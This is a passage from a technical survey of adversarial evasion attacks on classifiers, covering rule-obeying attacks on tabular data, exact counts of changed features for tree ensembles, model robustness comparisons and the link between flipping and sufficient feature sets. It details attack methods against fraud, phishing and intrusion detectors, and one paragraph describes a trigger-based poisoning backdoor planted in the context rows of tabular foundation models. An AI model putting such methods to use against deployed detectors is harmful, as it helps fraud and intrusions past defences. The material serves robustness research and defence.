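An input counts as a success for the attacker only if it obeys every rule, so these successes show that rules alone don't stop an attack. But testing a model with only a weak attack might make the rules seem to protect it. An earlier gradient attack by some of the same researchers also used penalties, but reduced its step size on a fixed schedule. It lowered the accuracy of one phishing model only from 93.6% to 91.9%. The new gradient attack, which adjusts its steps according to its progress, lowered the same model's accuracy to 10.9% with the same rules and the same limit on how much the input could change.

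The botnet data come closest to a case where the rules protect the model. The gradient attack failed on all five networks. The genetic search reduced one network's accuracy to 0% and another's to 41%, barely affected a third, and had no effect on the other two. With ten times as many search steps, the accuracy of the second and third networks also fell to zero, but the last two still withstood the attack. All five faced the same 360 rules, so the rules can't be the only reason those two withstood it.

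Simonetto and colleagues also raised the limit on the size of the change tenfold. On the botnet data, no network lost more than nine percentage points of accuracy, but on the phishing data, every network ended with an accuracy of 2.3% or less. Evidently, the limit had been the main obstacle for the phishing attacks, while the main obstacle for the botnet attacks was the difficulty of finding valid inputs.

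These experiments show that an attack can succeed while obeying the rules. They don't show how few features it needs, because they measured the overall size of the changes. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used the same attack to test over 200 models across five applications, along with seven defences modelled on ones for images. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, the benchmark discards altered inputs that break the rules.

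### Changing related features together

Some dependencies are too complicated to write down as rules, and an attacker may not know the exact formula. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) uses regression models for these cases. If the attack changes a person's height or weight, for example, it also has to adjust their body mass index. The regression model predicts a suitable value for the dependent feature from the features that influence it. This only works if the dependencies aren't circular.

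The researchers judge how suspicious the altered input looks by comparing it with genuine inputs from the class the model now assigns to it. The choice of class matters because a combination of income and debt that is ordinary among rejected loan applicants might be very unusual among approved ones.

Adjusting related features can make an attack more conspicuous, as the two-feature example shows. When the class averages differ by 1, lowering feature 1 by 0.5 brings a typical input to the boundary, at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.3. If a regression model also lowers feature 2 by 0.9 times as much, most of the effect on the score cancels out, and the attacker has to lower feature 1 by 2.63, which gives a squared distance of 6.9. About half of genuine inputs have a squared distance from their average above 1.3, but only 3% have one above 6.9. The adjustment has this effect because the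 classes differ only in feature 1.

Adjusting the correlated feature to match makes more sense when an exact formula links the features, as with body mass index, because any mismatch would reveal the attack. If the correlation is looser, the attacker may do better to leave the other feature unchanged.

Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, look for small edits that change a decision and are easy to explain. Instead of penalising each changed feature separately, they penalise pairs:

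Σ W_ij · σ(|δ_i|) · σ(|δ_j|).

Here δ_i is the change to feature i, and σ rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as the change grows. The weight W_ij is close to 0 for strongly correlated features and close to 1 for unrelated ones, so changing related features together incurs little penalty.

They compared this penalty with a smooth version of the ordinary L0 count on seven datasets, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table shows the average number of features changed by edits of about the median L2 size.

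| Dataset | Features | Correlation penalty | Ordinary L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Phoneme | 5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Wine | 13 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Digits | 64 | 2.7 | 21.8 |
| Insurance customers | 85 | 13.8 | 31.6 |

Surprisingly, the method that also respects correlations changed fewer features on the digits than the one that only penalizes the number of changes. A perfect L0 search would never need more features than another method on the same input, so the ordinary penalty was almost certainly far from the minimum there. The pair penalty may remove more features because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changed features. Adding a second feature creates one new pair, but adding a twenty-first creates 20. Iris was the exception, where respecting the correlations took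 two features instead of one.

These edits start from inputs the classifier misclassified and move them to the correct class. Such inputs may lie closer to the boundary than a typical correctly classified input, so an attacker could need more changes than the table suggests.

### Raw values and engineered features

In many systems, the attacker cannot directly change the classifier's input features. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraud detector with about 250 engineered features, including totals, averages and counts over various periods, which a program calculates from raw details of card payments. The fraudster controls only the raw details, such as the amount, time, location and choice of card.

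Changing one raw value can therefore change many columns. If a card's payments over the past hour add up to 1,200, and the fraudster cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total falls to 1,150. Every other total and average that includes the payment changes too, along with any ratio based on them. Changing the time of the payment alters which earlier payments fall within each period. Switching to another stolen card has a greater effect, because it resets every feature that tracks the card's history. For example, the number of payments in the past day goes back to 1.

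Changing a single engineered feature can be much harder than editing one column. To raise the number of payments in the past day from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move seven other payments into that period, which would also change every other feature that depends on them. An attack that edits the columns directly may therefore produce a combination of values that no set of real payments could.

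The number of columns that differ is thus a poor guide to how much the attacker has to control. Suppose that features 2 to 6 of the toy classifier are all computed from one raw value, and that the attacker can set all five to 0 by changing it. This takes 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 off the margin of 6.5 and flips the decision. The attack changes five columns, while the smallest set that flips the decision has two, yet the attacker needs to control only one raw value. Experiments that assign features to the attacker at random, like those of Sheatsley and colleagues, miss this effect because features computed from the same raw value change together. Their intrusion-detection data contain such groups, since many of the features summarise the same recent connections.

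Melo and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in raw changes and asked fraud experts to rate how much effort each would take. On a scale where making every change to the maximum scores 100, disguising the network scores 3, faking the location 4, changing the amount up to 26, using a new card number 33, and switching to a completely different card 49. They then attacked a detector based on decision trees, using real online payments. Even a random search succeeded between about 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the total effort allowed, and the two card changes were especially effective.

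They also retrained the detector on attacked payments, recalculating or estimating the engineered features after each raw change. Retraining prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the retrained detectors still worked, while the original did no better than guessing. But the retrained detectors performed 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments.

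## How the type of model changes the number

Models with the same accuracy on the same data can differ widely in how many features an attacker must change to fool them. In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and chose 100 test images that every model classified correctly. For each model and image, they looked for the smallest number of pixels an attacker would have to change to alter the decision. Because they used only correctly classified images, no model gets a low count just for being inaccurate.

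Two of the seven models, boosted trees and a random forest, are ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees, and the sign of the total decides the class. In boosted trees, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest trains its trees independently. The other five models are two linear classifiers, a small neural network, a kernel support vector machine (SVM), and an ensemble of linear classifiers. The SVM compares the input with stored training examples. The ensemble of linear classifiers computes 30 linear scores for each class and uses the highest.

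| Model | Test error | Pixel counts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, L1-regularised | 1.5% | Exact |
| Linear, L2-regularised | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network (three hidden layers) | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Kernel SVM | 0.25% | Best effort |

The five non-linear models each made four or five errors on the 1,990 test images, so any difference in robustness between them has little to do with accuracy.

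### Finding the exact minimum for trees

A tree ensemble's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the attacker need only consider the intervals between thresholds rather than every possible feature value. This let Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear conditions, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

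The program has a variable for each split, equal to 1 if the answer to its question is yes and 0 if it is no. Other variables mark which leaves are active, and each tree must have exactly one active leaf. The values of the active leaves must add up to a wrong decision.

A small example, adapted from theirs, has one tree and two features. The tree first asks whether x₁ < 2. If so, it asks whether x₁ < 1 and outputs −2 for yes and 1 for no. Otherwise it asks whether x₂ < 1 and outputs −1 for yes and 2 for no. The input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 3 gets −2, and the attacker wants a score of at least 0. Write a, b and c for the answers to the three questions and l₁ to l₄ for the leaves. The program is to minimise

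(1 − b) + c

subject to:

- b ≤ a, because a number below 1 is also below 2
- l₁ + l₂ = a and l₃ + l₄ = 1 − a, so that the first answer selects one side of the tree
- l₁ ≤ b ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ c ≤ 1 − l₄, so that the second answer selects the leaf
- −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0, so that the decision is wrong.

The term 1 − b equals 1 if x₁ is outside its original interval, and c equals 1 if x₂ is outside its own. The minimum is therefore the smallest number of changed features. Here it is 1, because raising x₁ to 1.5 leads to the leaf with value 1.

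A real ensemble has thousands of these variables, but the program grows only in proportion to the size of the model. It can also include some of the domain rules from the previous section. For instance, one extra equation ensures that exactly one column of a one-hot encoded category is set to 1.

Solving the program can still take a very long time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by turning a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree. With 13 clauses, a tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −13 if it is false. The total is 13 if all the clauses are true, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the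 puzzle. This holds however far the input is from the original, so choosing a different distance measure doesn't make the problem easier in general.

That result is about the worst case, but the commercial solver Gurobi found the exact minimum for every image on the ordinary tree ensembles in the experiment.

The same approach can test a particular set of controllable features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) removed every split on a feature the attacker may not change, keeping only the branch that the input follows. Because attacks on trees tend to reuse a small share of the features, this made the search 7.7 times faster on average, which was their aim. The pruning can also rule out an attack. If the solver proves that the pruned ensemble has no adversarial example within the permitted size of change, an attacker who controls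 only the remaining features can't succeed on that input.

Quicker methods exist for when an exact answer isn't necessary. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes an input by the leaf it reaches in each tree and improves the attack by moving to neighbouring combinations of leaves. Like the attacks on neural networks, this one gives only an upper limit.

### Why the trees came last

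The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool, whether measured by L0 or by the three other distances. The kernel SVM was apparently the hardest. The neural network and the ensemble of linear classifiers were about equally robust. The L1-regularised linear model was considerably less robust than the L2-regularised one.

The top of this ranking is less certain than the bottom. The counts for the neural network and the SVM come from a greedy search that changed one pixel at a time, trying a grid of values for each. A better attack might need fewer pixels, so the SVM's lead could partly reflect a weak search. The counts for the trees and the ensemble of linear classifiers are exact, so comparing them doesn't have this problem. Those models were about equally accurate, but changing the trees' decisions still took fewer changes to the input.

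Kantchelian and colleagues point out that boosted trees are extremely non-linear and yet even easier to fool than neural networks. Adversarial examples therefore can't be explained entirely by neural networks behaving almost linearly near each input, which was a common explanation at the time.

They don't explain in detail why trees are so fragile, but the way the models use a pixel suggests a reason. The SVM in the experiment measures the similarity between an input x and a stored example s as

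exp(−0.04 · Σ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²).

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so changing one pixel changes the sum by at most 1 and each similarity by at most about 4%. The final score can change by a larger percentage because it is a difference between such similarities. A tree ensemble has no comparable limit on the effect of a single pixel. If hundreds of trees test the same pixel, changing it can send the input to a different leaf in all of them.

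### Concentrated and evenly spread weights

The two linear models had the same error rate, so the difference between them comes from how they distribute their weights. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights during training. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares. (The names refer to the weights here, not to the size of the attacker's change.)

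Two linear models classify inputs made of ten features, each 0 or 1. The first has weights of 5, 3 and 2, followed by seven zeros, and the second gives every feature a weight of 1. If both models subtract 5.5 from the weighted sum, both have a margin of 4.5 on an input where all ten features equal 1. L1 regularisation penalises the models equally because each set of weights adds up to 10. Under L2, the penalty is 38 for the concentrated weights and 10 for the even ones, so training favours the even weights.

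| Attacker | Concentrated weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest features, if the attacker chooses | 1 | 5 |
| Success with 1 random feature | 10% | 0% |
| Success with 3 random features | 36% | 0% |
| Success with 5 random features | 64% | 100% |
| Success with 7 random features | 88% | 100% |

An attacker who can choose which features to control needs only the first feature to change the concentrated model's decision, but needs five to change the even model's. Kantchelian and colleagues say the L1-regularised model is fragile because small changes to a few heavily weighted pixels can change its output a lot.

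The order can reverse when the attacker's features are random. An attacker with any five features can defeat the even model, but one with five random features fails against the concentrated model 36% of the time, because most of that model's features have no effect. The experiment let the attacker choose every pixel, so its ranking might differ for an attacker with random pixels.

### Training trees to withstand changed pixels

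Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make the boosted trees harder to fool, using a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they altered every training image to reduce the current ensemble's margin as much as possible by changing at most 28 pixels. They chose 28 because it is the length of the picture's diagonal and because changing that few pixels would not make a person read a 2 as a 6. They then trained the next tree on both the original and altered images, with the correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds and 11,876 training images, this produced more than 11 million altered examples, though the model never trained on more than 24,000 images at a time.

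The exact solver would have been far too slow for this, so they used a greedy search that repeatedly changes the single most effective pixel. Even that is slow if it runs the whole model once for each possible threshold crossing. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth four can have 15,000 splits, so each changed pixel would take about 60 million comparisons. Their algorithm follows all the paths that the input could take with one changed pixel, and visits each of the ensemble's 31,000 or so nodes at most once.

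The hardened ensemble needed deeper trees, but made four test errors instead of five. It replaced the kernel SVM as the most robust model in the comparison in L0, but was significantly less robust than the ordinary boosted trees in L1, L2 and L∞.

These results can occur together because an attack may change many pixels by very little. Suppose that fooling one model takes a single pixel moved across its full range, while fooling another takes 25 pixels moved by 0.02 each. The second model needs 25 times as many changed pixels, but the change is half as large in L1, a tenth as large in L2 and a fiftieth as large in L∞. The L0 result is the relevant one if the attacker controls only a few pixels, but hardening has made the model easier to fool for an attacker who can make faint changes everywhere.

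The L0 improvement may also be smaller than measured, because the hardened model's counts are upper limits, while those for the ordinary trees are exact. The solver hadn't finished searching for the hardened model's minimum after a day, so the researchers started it from the greedy attack's solution and took the best result after an hour. They had also trained the model against that same attack, so a different search might find smaller sets, as with the network trained against Sparse-PGD. The researchers leave open whether the method would work on other data.

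### Exact counts for simpler trees

Exact counting is much easier for some tree models. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows which tree models make it hard. A single tree is one of the easy cases. Each leaf accepts a range of values for each feature, so the number of changes needed to reach a leaf is the number of the input's features that fall outside that leaf's ranges. The minimum number of features an attacker must control is the smallest of these counts among the leaves with a different class.

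An ensemble of stumps (trees with only one split) is nearly as easy. Its score is a sum of contributions from each feature, so Wang and colleagues can rank the features as in the toy classifier. The same question is NP-complete for L1 and L2. With those distances, the attacker has to divide a budget among features that use up different amounts of it, whereas in L0 every changed feature counts as one. Once an ensemble has several trees with at least two levels of splits, the problem is NP-complete in L0 too.

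They tested ensembles of 20 stumps that another group's method had trained to withstand small changes to every feature:

| Data | Error without attack | Error if one feature may change | Features that can change safely, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.4% | 95.6% | 0.04 |
| Diabetes | 29.2% | 100% | 0 |
| Photographs of shoes | 7.5% | 16.4% | 2.09 |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 1.7% | 4.5% | 3.33 |
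| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 4.5% | 26.4% | 1.22 |

These results are exact, so no better attack can lower them. On the 2s and 6s, the pair that Kantchelian and colleagues used, an attacker must change a little over two pixels on average to flip the decision. This model had been trained to resist shifts of up to 0.3 in every pixel, but that training did not cover larger changes to a few pixels. Adversarial boosting showed the reverse, with a model that was more robust in L0 but more fragile in L∞.

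The stumps are an extreme case of concentrated weights, because twenty stumps can use at most 20 of the 784 pixels. An attacker who controls a random tenth of the image therefore controls, on average, at most two pixels that affect the decision. Wang and colleagues report exact L0 counts only for stumps, so the results don't show how robust large ensembles of deep trees would be.

### Recent comparisons on tabular data

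Newer comparisons cover many more kinds of model, but most limit the size of the change and let the attacker alter any feature that the domain's rules allow. They rank the models without showing how many features an attacker needs.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with the rule-obeying attack of Simonetto and colleagues, which combines gradient steps with a genetic search. Two of the models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, which are transformers trained in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. They classify new rows by reading a set of labelled examples, called the context, and need no further training.

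The table shows six of the nine models and their accuracy, before and under attack, on the class that the attacker wants to disguise. TabNet and STG are neural networks designed for tabular data, and XGBoost is a widely used form of boosted trees.

| Model | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 5.5% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
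| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

On every dataset, both tree ensembles and both foundation models fell between the most and the least robust of the five neural networks tested. The 2016 ranking, in which trees were the least robust, therefore doesn't hold for these data and this attack. Knowing only that a model is a neural network also doesn't help much in predicting its robustness, since STG kept most of its accuracy on all three datasets and TabNet lost nearly all of it.

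The trees had an advantage in this test because they have no gradient, which left the attack with only its genetic search. That search may also have stopped too early. When Djilani and colleagues extended it from 50 to 200 rounds, the accuracy of both foundation models on phishing addresses fell by more than half. A stronger search might change the order again.

Two comparisons from 2026 also include foundation models. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked XGBoost and two foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on two sets of network traffic. They crafted the input changes using a small neural network as a substitute for each model. All three models were vulnerable, and in most settings the crafted changes worked better than random noise of the same maximum size. But the attacker could change all 75 or 114 features, so the experiment doesn't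 show how many an attacker must control.

Foundation models also have a weakness that the number of changed input features doesn't measure. Nassiri and colleagues altered ten of the 2,000 context rows, adding a trigger pattern and labelling them harmless. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then accepted 96% of malicious connections with the same trigger, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. This attack is poisoning as well as evasion, because the attacker must control some of the context.

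*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that TabPFN outperformed XGBoost, on average over 49 datasets, under all eight kinds of disturbance tested, including added noise, corrupted context and distorted feature values. The study did not count changed features. TabPFN already led by 0.026 on clean data, and its lead shrank under five of the eight disturbances, so much of its advantage comes from better general performance rather than greater resistance to disturbance.

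*TabAttackBench* reports the share of features changed for logistic regression and three neural networks on 11 datasets. Its attacks minimise or limit the size of the change, so the shares mostly reflect how each attack works. On the numerical datasets, attacks with an L∞ limit typically changed 80% to 100% of the features, while an L2 attack called DeepFool changed between 17% and 80%. On two datasets, another L2 attack changed no features in the logistic regression inputs, so it failed to flip any correct decisions. Logistic regression was the easiest model to fool on numerical data, but the benchmark didn't include tree models.

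### A modern exact comparison

The closest modern counterpart to the 2016 experiment is the phishing study by Allagan and colleagues. They compared logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees on 300 phishing sites that all four models had detected. Each of the 30 features can be suspicious, neutral or legitimate, and the attacker may only make features look more legitimate. They rate the difficulty of a one-step change at 1 for surface features, such as the form of a link, and at 4 for features such as the age of the domain, which take weeks to change.

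The researchers searched the possible edits in order of total cost, so the first edit that fooled the model was the lowest-cost one. This method finds the exact minimum cost for any type of model, and it is practical here because the sites have few features, each with only three values. The median cost was 2 for all four models. Since every step costs at least 1, changing one or two features was enough on at least half of the sites that could evade detection within the budget. Some sites might need even fewer changes, because the lowest-cost edit doesn't always change the fewest features.

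Attacks on logistic regression varied least, with their changes most concentrated on a few features, and attacks on XGBoost varied most. Because the number of features an attacker must control is a small whole number, models with the same median can still differ somewhat in robustness.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features matters more than the choice of model, and support this with a short proof. If at least half of the detected sites can evade a classifier through one edit at the lowest possible cost, the median cost for that classifier can't be higher than that. The proof is correct, but it applies only to classifiers that meet this condition. A model that ignored all the low-cost features would not meet it, so the proof doesn't rule out a more robust type of model. The evidence that model type made little difference comes from the experiment, which covers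 four models on one dataset.

The kind of data may explain why the type of model mattered more in 2016. The information in an image of a digit is spread over hundreds of pixels, so models can differ in how many pixels they rely on. In a table, one feature may contain nearly all the information. Before their experiments, Nassiri and colleagues checked how well each feature could classify the traffic by itself, using a single threshold. In one dataset, seven features were each more than 97% accurate, and in the other, one feature reached 98.9%. The researchers removed these features as possible shortcuts. If these features had stayed in, any of the three models could have learned to rely on one of them, and an attacker might then have needed to control only that feature.

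## What the smallest decision-changing sets show about a model

The size of the smallest flipping set is the number of features an attacker must control to change the decision on one input. To judge where a model is open to attack, a defender also needs to know which features are in that set and how many other sets would work. Research on explaining classifiers studies the same sets under other names and offers exact definitions and a theorem that connects attack with defence.

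### Flipping sets and sufficient sets

Let v be an input, κ(x) the class that the classifier assigns to an input x, and c = κ(v) its decision on v.

- A set Y of features is a flipping set if some input x agrees with v on every feature outside Y and has κ(x) ≠ c.
- A set X of features is a sufficient set if every input x that agrees with v on all the features in X has κ(x) = c.

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) calls minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations because they answer the question "Why this class?" It calls minimal flipping sets contrastive explanations, which answer "Why not another class?"

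By definition, X is sufficient exactly when the features outside X do not form a flipping set. So an attack on v fails exactly when the features the attacker does not control form a sufficient set.

Adding features to a flipping set leaves it a flipping set, and the same is true of sufficient sets. We can therefore check that a set is minimal by removing each feature in turn, without trying every subset. But a minimal set need not be the smallest. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, reserve the word "minimum" for the smallest set.

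The toy classifier's all-ones input has a margin of 6.5, and its six features have weights of 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. A set flips the decision if its weights total at least 7. A set secures the decision if the weights outside it total at most 6.

| Minimal flipping sets | Number | Minimal sufficient sets | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 1 | Feature 1 and any other | 5 |
| Feature 1 and two of features 3 to 6 | 6 | Feature 2 and three of features 3 to 6 | 4 |
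| Features 2 to 6 | 1 | | |
| Total | 8 | Total | 9 |

This is why five of the 15 sets of four random features failed in the background section. Each left out feature 1 and one other feature, and those two form a sufficient set.

### How the two kinds of set determine each other

Each minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every minimal flipping set, and removing any feature would leave it with nothing in common with at least one of them. This makes it a minimal hitting set of the minimal flipping sets. Likewise, the minimal flipping sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, trace the result to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems.

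The proof is short:

1. Suppose that X is sufficient and that some flipping set Y has no feature in common with it. The attacker can then change the decision through Y while every feature in X keeps its value, which contradicts the sufficiency of X. So a sufficient set meets every flipping set.
2. Now suppose that X meets every minimal flipping set. The features outside X then contain no minimal flipping set. Since every flipping set contains a minimal one, they are not a flipping set at all, and X is sufficient.
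3. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that meet every minimal flipping set, and the minimal ones are the minimal hitting sets. Swapping the roles of X and Y proves the reverse.

Each of the toy classifier's eight minimal flipping sets contains at least one of features 2, 3, 4 and 5. Dropping feature 2 from this group would leave no feature in common with the set of features 1 and 2, and dropping feature 5 instead would leave none in common with the set of features 1, 5 and 6.

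The theorem also shows why two explanations of the intrusion-detection result called for such different defences. If the attacker needs to control only one of five key features, there are five minimal flipping sets of one feature each, and the only minimal sufficient set contains all five. If the attacker needs any two of 13 useful features, there are 78 minimal flipping sets, and a minimal sufficient set must contain 12 of the 13 features to include at least one from every flipping set.

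Even an incomplete list of sufficient sets gives a lower bound on the number of features an attacker must change. An attacker has to change at least one feature in every sufficient set, so if a defender finds three sufficient sets that share no features, no attack on that input can succeed with fewer than three features. In the toy classifier, features 1 and 6 form one sufficient set and features 2 to 5 form another, so the attacker needs at least two features, which is the true minimum.

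### Limiting the size of the changes

Huang and Marques-Silva extend both definitions to an attacker who can move the input v by at most a distance ε, by considering only inputs x within that distance. The duality still holds because the proof works whichever inputs x are allowed, as long as both definitions allow the same ones. For the same reason, it also holds if x must obey the rules of a domain.

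Limiting how far the attacker can move each feature can change which sets flip the decision. Suppose the toy classifier's features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the attacker can move each by at most 0.6. A flipping set needs a total weight of at least 11, so it must contain features 1 and 2 and at least three of the small ones. Keeping feature 1 fixed is therefore enough to prevent a flip, whereas without the limit the attacker could still flip the decision with features 2 to 6.

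A set of features that can flip the decision can still flip it when the limit is raised, but the set may no longer be minimal. Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of minimal sufficient sets never falls as the limit rises, but one of their examples contradicts this. It has two features, both equal to 1, and the decision flips if both drop to 0.5 or if either drops to 0. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker must change both features, so holding either one fixed preserves the decision, and each feature is a minimal sufficient set by itself. With a limit of 1, changing either feature flips the decision, so the only minimal sufficient set is the pair.

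### Finding one set and finding them all

Finding one minimal flipping set takes only one test per feature, although each test may be slow. The search starts with the attacker controlling every feature, then fixes the features one at a time. If fixing a feature leaves no adversarial example, the search releases it again. A similar search finds a minimal sufficient set by starting with every feature fixed and releasing them one by one.

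The order in which the search tries to remove features affects the size of the minimal flipping set it finds. On the all-ones input, if the search removes feature 1 first, it can't remove any of features 2 to 6, so it ends with a minimal set of five features. If it starts with feature 6 and works backwards, it ends with a minimal set of two, features 1 and 2.

Listing every minimal set is harder, and the number of minimal flipping sets can differ greatly from the number of minimal sufficient sets. For example, a classifier might check ten pairs of features in turn and change its decision as soon as it finds a pair in which both features have changed. It has ten minimal flipping sets, one for each pair. A minimal sufficient set contains one feature from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

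*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, for a single decision tree with 0/1 features, an algorithm can list all the minimal flipping sets in polynomial time. The algorithm goes through the leaves that have a different class. For each leaf, it collects the features on the path whose values would have to change, then discards any collection that contains a smaller one. A tree therefore never has more minimal flipping sets than leaves.

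### Whether the same features recur across inputs

Each flipping set belongs to one input, but sets that overlap across inputs can help describe the model as a whole. Cascioli and colleagues found a lot of overlap in tree ensembles. They plotted 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets, handwritten digits and web spam. In both, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

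These counts may include features that the attack changed unnecessarily, because it minimised the largest change to any feature rather than the number of features changed. A stronger test is whether an attacker can succeed using only the most frequently changed features. Across ten datasets with between 33 and 784 features, Cascioli and colleagues generated a few hundred adversarial examples, ranked the features by how often they changed, and restricted all later attacks to the top of the list. They started with the top 5% of features and added more, up to 40%, until a statistical test suggested that the restriction missed few attacks.

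The final lists contained 19.1% of the features on average. The restricted search missed an existing attack 6.4% of the time on average and 11.8% at worst. The table gives some results for boosted trees.

| Data | Features | Features on the list | Attacks missed | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 54 | 3 | 7.2% | Exact |
| Web spam | 254 | 21 | 5.5% | Exact |
| Vehicles | 101 | 33 | 9.4% | Exact |
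| Handwritten digits | 784 | 41 | 10.6% | Approximate |

For random forests, the miss rates are probably too low because a restricted search that ran out of time did not count as a miss. On one physics dataset, 70% of the exact searches ran out of time.

These are fixed sets, chosen once and used on every input. They work well because Cascioli and colleagues chose them from earlier attacks on the same model. However, the experiment doesn't show that securing the listed features would stop the attacks, because nobody ran the reverse test, with the listed features frozen and all the others free. In the classifier with ten pairs, for example, an attacker needs to control only one pair, so if that pair is secured, the attacker can still use any of the other nine.

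### Image classifiers that need few pixels

In a related experiment, described in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) measured how little of an image a network needs to keep its decision. They masked pixels one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, to keep the network at least 99% confident of its original decision. On ImageNet, where they used a faster version of the search, one network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels for 90% confidence.

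They also kept exactly 5% of each CIFAR-10 test image, about 51 pixels, and measured the accuracy of networks trained on whole images:

| Network | Whole image | 5% of pixels, chosen | 5% of pixels, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

People shown the chosen pixels named the right class only 19% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. In the ImageNet photographs, many of the chosen pixels lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, for example, the pixels traced the plate and the table.

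An attacker who doesn't control those few pixels may still be able to change the decision, because Carter and colleagues tested only one replacement for the masked pixels, the average colour of the dataset. A true sufficient set must preserve the decision under every possible replacement. Their networks were also slightly more confident on the chosen 5% than on the whole image, so adding pixels could weaken the decision. Adding pixels to a true sufficient set can't do this, and the duality theorem depends on that property.

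The chosen pixels were also specific to one trained network. A ResNet18 classified images reduced to its own chosen pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, reached 25.8% on the same images. New networks trained on such reduced images still reached nearly full accuracy, which Carter and colleagues take as evidence that the pixels carry real patterns in the data. However, part of that accuracy may come from how the pixels were chosen. A network picked them to support a particular class, so their positions alone could reveal the class.

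Researchers also disagree about what the size of these sets means. Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) found larger sets for misclassified images, and found that the sets' size and position differ between network architectures. Until someone explains the disagreement, a set's size is not a reliable sign that a decision is fragile.

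### From minimal sets to an attack surface

For one input, the complete list of minimal flipping sets shows exactly which groups of features let an attacker change the decision. It also gives the attacker's success rate for any number of randomly chosen features. A single set supports much weaker conclusions, even if it is the smallest.

One reason is that an input can have many minimal sets. In the model with ten equal weights from the previous section, any five features flip the decision, so there are 252 minimal sets. The model with concentrated weights has only two: the first feature alone, and the second and third together. An input with 41 features, as in the intrusion-detection data, could in theory have up to 269 billion.

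Images often have several sufficient sets too. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides each photograph into small regions and looks for minimal groups of regions that keep at least 90% of the original score when everything else is blurred. Its search follows several promising groups at once so that it can find more than one sufficient set per photograph.

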